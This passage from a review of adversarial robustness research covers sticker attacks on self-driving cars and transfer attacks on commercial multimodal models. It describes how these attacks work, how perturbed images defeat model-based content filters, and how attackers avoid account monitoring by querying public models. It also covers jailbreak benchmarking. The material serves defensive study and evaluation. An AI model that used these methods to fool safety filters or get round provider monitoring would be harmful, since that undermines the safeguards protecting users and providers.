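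The low driving speed in the tests may have made the cars look safer than they are. The cars were tested at 5 mph in a rooftop car park, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 mph they would have less than four seconds. If a sticker had a 90% chance of hiding the sign during each second, independently of the other seconds, the sign would have a 10% chance of staying hidden throughout the slow approach and a 68% chance throughout the fast one.

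Wang and colleagues also tested the commercial cars only with attacks that hide a sign, the type that memory makes harder. SIB has another version that makes a detector detect a sign that isn't there. Its calculated success rate against a car with memory is 87.6% on the known detector and 64.2% on unseen ones, far above the rates for hiding a sign.

### Small perturbations against commercial multimodal models

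An attacker who uploads a picture to a multimodal model such as GPT-5.4 avoids the camera, so small digital perturbations reach the model largely intact. The model's weights are still hidden, so the attacker uses public image encoders f₁ to f_M in their place. In its simplest form, the attack solves

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: the average over encoders m of cos( f_m(x + δ), f_m(x_t) )

where x is the original picture, x_t is a target picture of something else, and cos measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. If the commercial model has learned features similar to those of the public encoders, it will describe the altered picture as if it showed the target.

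In September 2026, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reported results for a refined version called O-Attack. They had each commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target, and counted a success when a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5 out of 1. These are the success rates at three L-infinity budgets, in percent:

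| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Average | 47.7 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time across ten commercial models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. For six of the models, it also cut average accuracy on specific questions about a picture from 60.7% to 16.1%.

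Nie and colleagues also give normalised L2 sizes for the perturbations. If these are root-mean-square changes per colour value, the three budgets correspond to L2 norms of about 9.6, 13.4 and 16.6 on a 224 by 224 picture. All three are far beyond a certified radius of 3 but within the range of budgets that Kang and colleagues used to train their L2 classifiers. Norm-bounded training is therefore at least aimed at perturbations of this size, though it is not aimed at road-sign stickers.

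A weaker attack would have made the same kind of product look much safer. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) used basic PGD on public models to disrupt the answers of commercial ones. With small budgets, the commercial models still described the original picture accurately. With a budget of 1.0, which allows any picture, GPT-5.1 and three other models described things that weren't there, while Grok 4 refused to answer. O-Attack has a different aim, but its results at 8/255 show that hidden weights don't protect against small perturbations, although someone who relied on the weaker test might have concluded that they do.

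### Two tests that rank the models differently

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reported a second measurement in October 2026, using 100 pairs of pictures and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Its attack, VISTA, first covers parts of a picture and queries a multimodal model about the result to learn which regions matter most to its answers. When VISTA queried a public model, the attack succeeded on 93% of pictures against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the commercial model itself raised the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%.

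These rates use a looser threshold for success, a similarity of at least 0.3. GPT-5's description matched at least one of three keywords for the target picture in 88% of cases but all three in only 19%, so many of the successes are partial.

Both papers also tested two older attacks, and their results conflict:

| Attack | GPT-5 (October) | GPT-5.4 (September) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (October) | Claude 4.6 (September) |
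|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96.0% | 29.1% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 92.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 50.2% |

Claude looks far more robust than GPT in October's results but less robust in September's. October's looser threshold could explain its higher figures for GPT, but it would also raise the figures for Claude, which are lower. The papers used different pictures, and they may have used different public encoders and versions of Claude. Because their results disagree so much, neither paper supports a firm ranking of the commercial models.

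### Do longer reasoning, filters and monitoring help?

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that using more computation at answer time can make a model more robust, but tests with small image perturbations have found no clear benefit. In Nie and colleagues' tests, raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to high reasoning effort increased O-Attack's success rate from 64% to 70%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 60% of images with extended thinking and 64% without it.

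Both differences are small enough to be due to chance in samples of about 100 pictures, so Nie and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning can strengthen the attack is also uncertain. Reasoning may help little because it starts from the encoder's output, and if that output already represents the target picture, further reasoning may not reveal the deception.

Filters look more promising against jailbreaks than against adversarial images. Early detectors of adversarial images searched for traces of small perturbations and were largely ineffective. A filter for a language model can judge the meaning of the request or the reply, so it could stop a harmful answer even if the prompt lies far outside any L2 ball used in training. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that input and output classifiers work well in practice.

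In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues warn that tests can overstate a filter's benefit if the filter resembles the model that judges whether attacks succeed. Suppose the same model does both jobs and misses 10% of harmful replies. Out of 100 harmful replies, the filter lets 10 through and the judge calls all 10 safe, so the measured success rate is 0% when the true rate is 10%.

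Attackers can also target the model used as a filter. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to detect pictures of violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. Perturbing the pictures lowered the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither test included the providers' own moderation systems, which may combine several checks. But the results suggest that a multimodal model used as an image filter would itself need to be robust to small perturbations, so a norm-bounded test of the filter would be useful.

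Account monitoring would probably do little against these image attacks. VISTA needs 121 queries per picture when it queries the commercial model, which a provider might notice. But an attacker can query a public model instead and send the commercial model only the final picture, which lowers the success rate by just four to six points.

Model updates can quickly make a published result obsolete. M-Attack's developers claimed over 90% success against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, but Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same attack against GPT-5.4. Differences in testing may explain part of the drop. But O-Attack reached 77.2% on GPT-5.4, so the model's resistance to the older attack did not make it robust in general.

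Outsiders often can't tell why a product resists an attack. *PHANTOM* (2026), for example, tests jailbreaks that combine pictures and text on six commercial models through their public interfaces, so its results depend on any filters the providers run as well as on the models. Schwinn and colleagues describe the same problem with the first computed suffixes, which worked on proprietary models in 2023 until developers updated some of those models. It remains unclear whether the developers made the models more robust or added a safeguard around them.

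### Do language models need a measurable target like the norm ball?

Schwinn and colleagues and Rando and colleagues argue that research on language-model robustness lacks the clear objectives that norms gave image research. Schwinn and colleagues define the quantity that a robustness test should estimate as

W(x) = the maximum over x′ in C(x) of d( f(x), f(x′) )

where C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for x, and d measures how much the model's output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) can be a norm ball, and d can be 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Attacks and certificates then bound W(x) from below and above.

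There is no agreed definition of how far a jailbreak may change a prompt or of which replies count as harmful. Limiting the norm of a change to an image helps keep its true label the same, but a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious reason to limit changes to the prompt. What counts as harmful is also a matter of judgement, and developers train their models to follow different policies.

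Text attacks are also less able to find the worst-case input. Text is discrete, which makes gradients less useful, and people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do, according to both papers. Unlike image and embedding attacks, text attacks with no limit can still fail against a vulnerable model, so a low success rate may reflect a robust model or a poor attack.

Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tasks to separate these possibilities. One is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. The tester knows that a successful prompt exists, so if an attack fails to extract the key, its search was inadequate. No one has to judge whether a reply is harmful. They also suggest testing for easily recognised outputs such as slurs, and giving researchers access to fixed versions of commercial models.

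Rando and colleagues would keep both research that exposes real vulnerabilities and research that aims at scientific understanding, but judge them by different standards. Exposing a vulnerability can be valuable without a formal definition of harm if the danger is clear, whereas work aimed at understanding should address a problem defined precisely enough to measure progress. They note that robustness within norm balls remains largely unsolved after a decade, and see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers can't solve well-defined ones.

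Both papers discuss the opposing view, that norms were easy to work with but drew effort towards the wrong threats. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of image research focused on norm balls, and describe a view that the field is only now tackling real security problems. Schwinn and colleagues concede that image defences with strong norm scores may fail against colour changes, weather or patches. They add that people, not automated attacks, discovered the past-tense jailbreaks. A benchmark built around automated attacks would have missed them.

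The hidden-key task has the same weakness. It would measure how well an algorithm searches for a known string, but CAT's results show that a model can resist computed suffixes and still comply with reworded requests. Progress on the task would help researchers build better automated attacks, but it would be only weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness within norm balls is necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness in general. The argument works well for commercial models that accept uploaded pictures, because anyone can submit a perturbation of 8/255, and a model that fails under it has a real weakness. It works less well for whole products, where other components may compensate for the model's failures. A chatbot may block harmful replies with a filter even if its language model fails every embedding-space test, and a car may keep track of a sign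 that its detector misses in half the frames.
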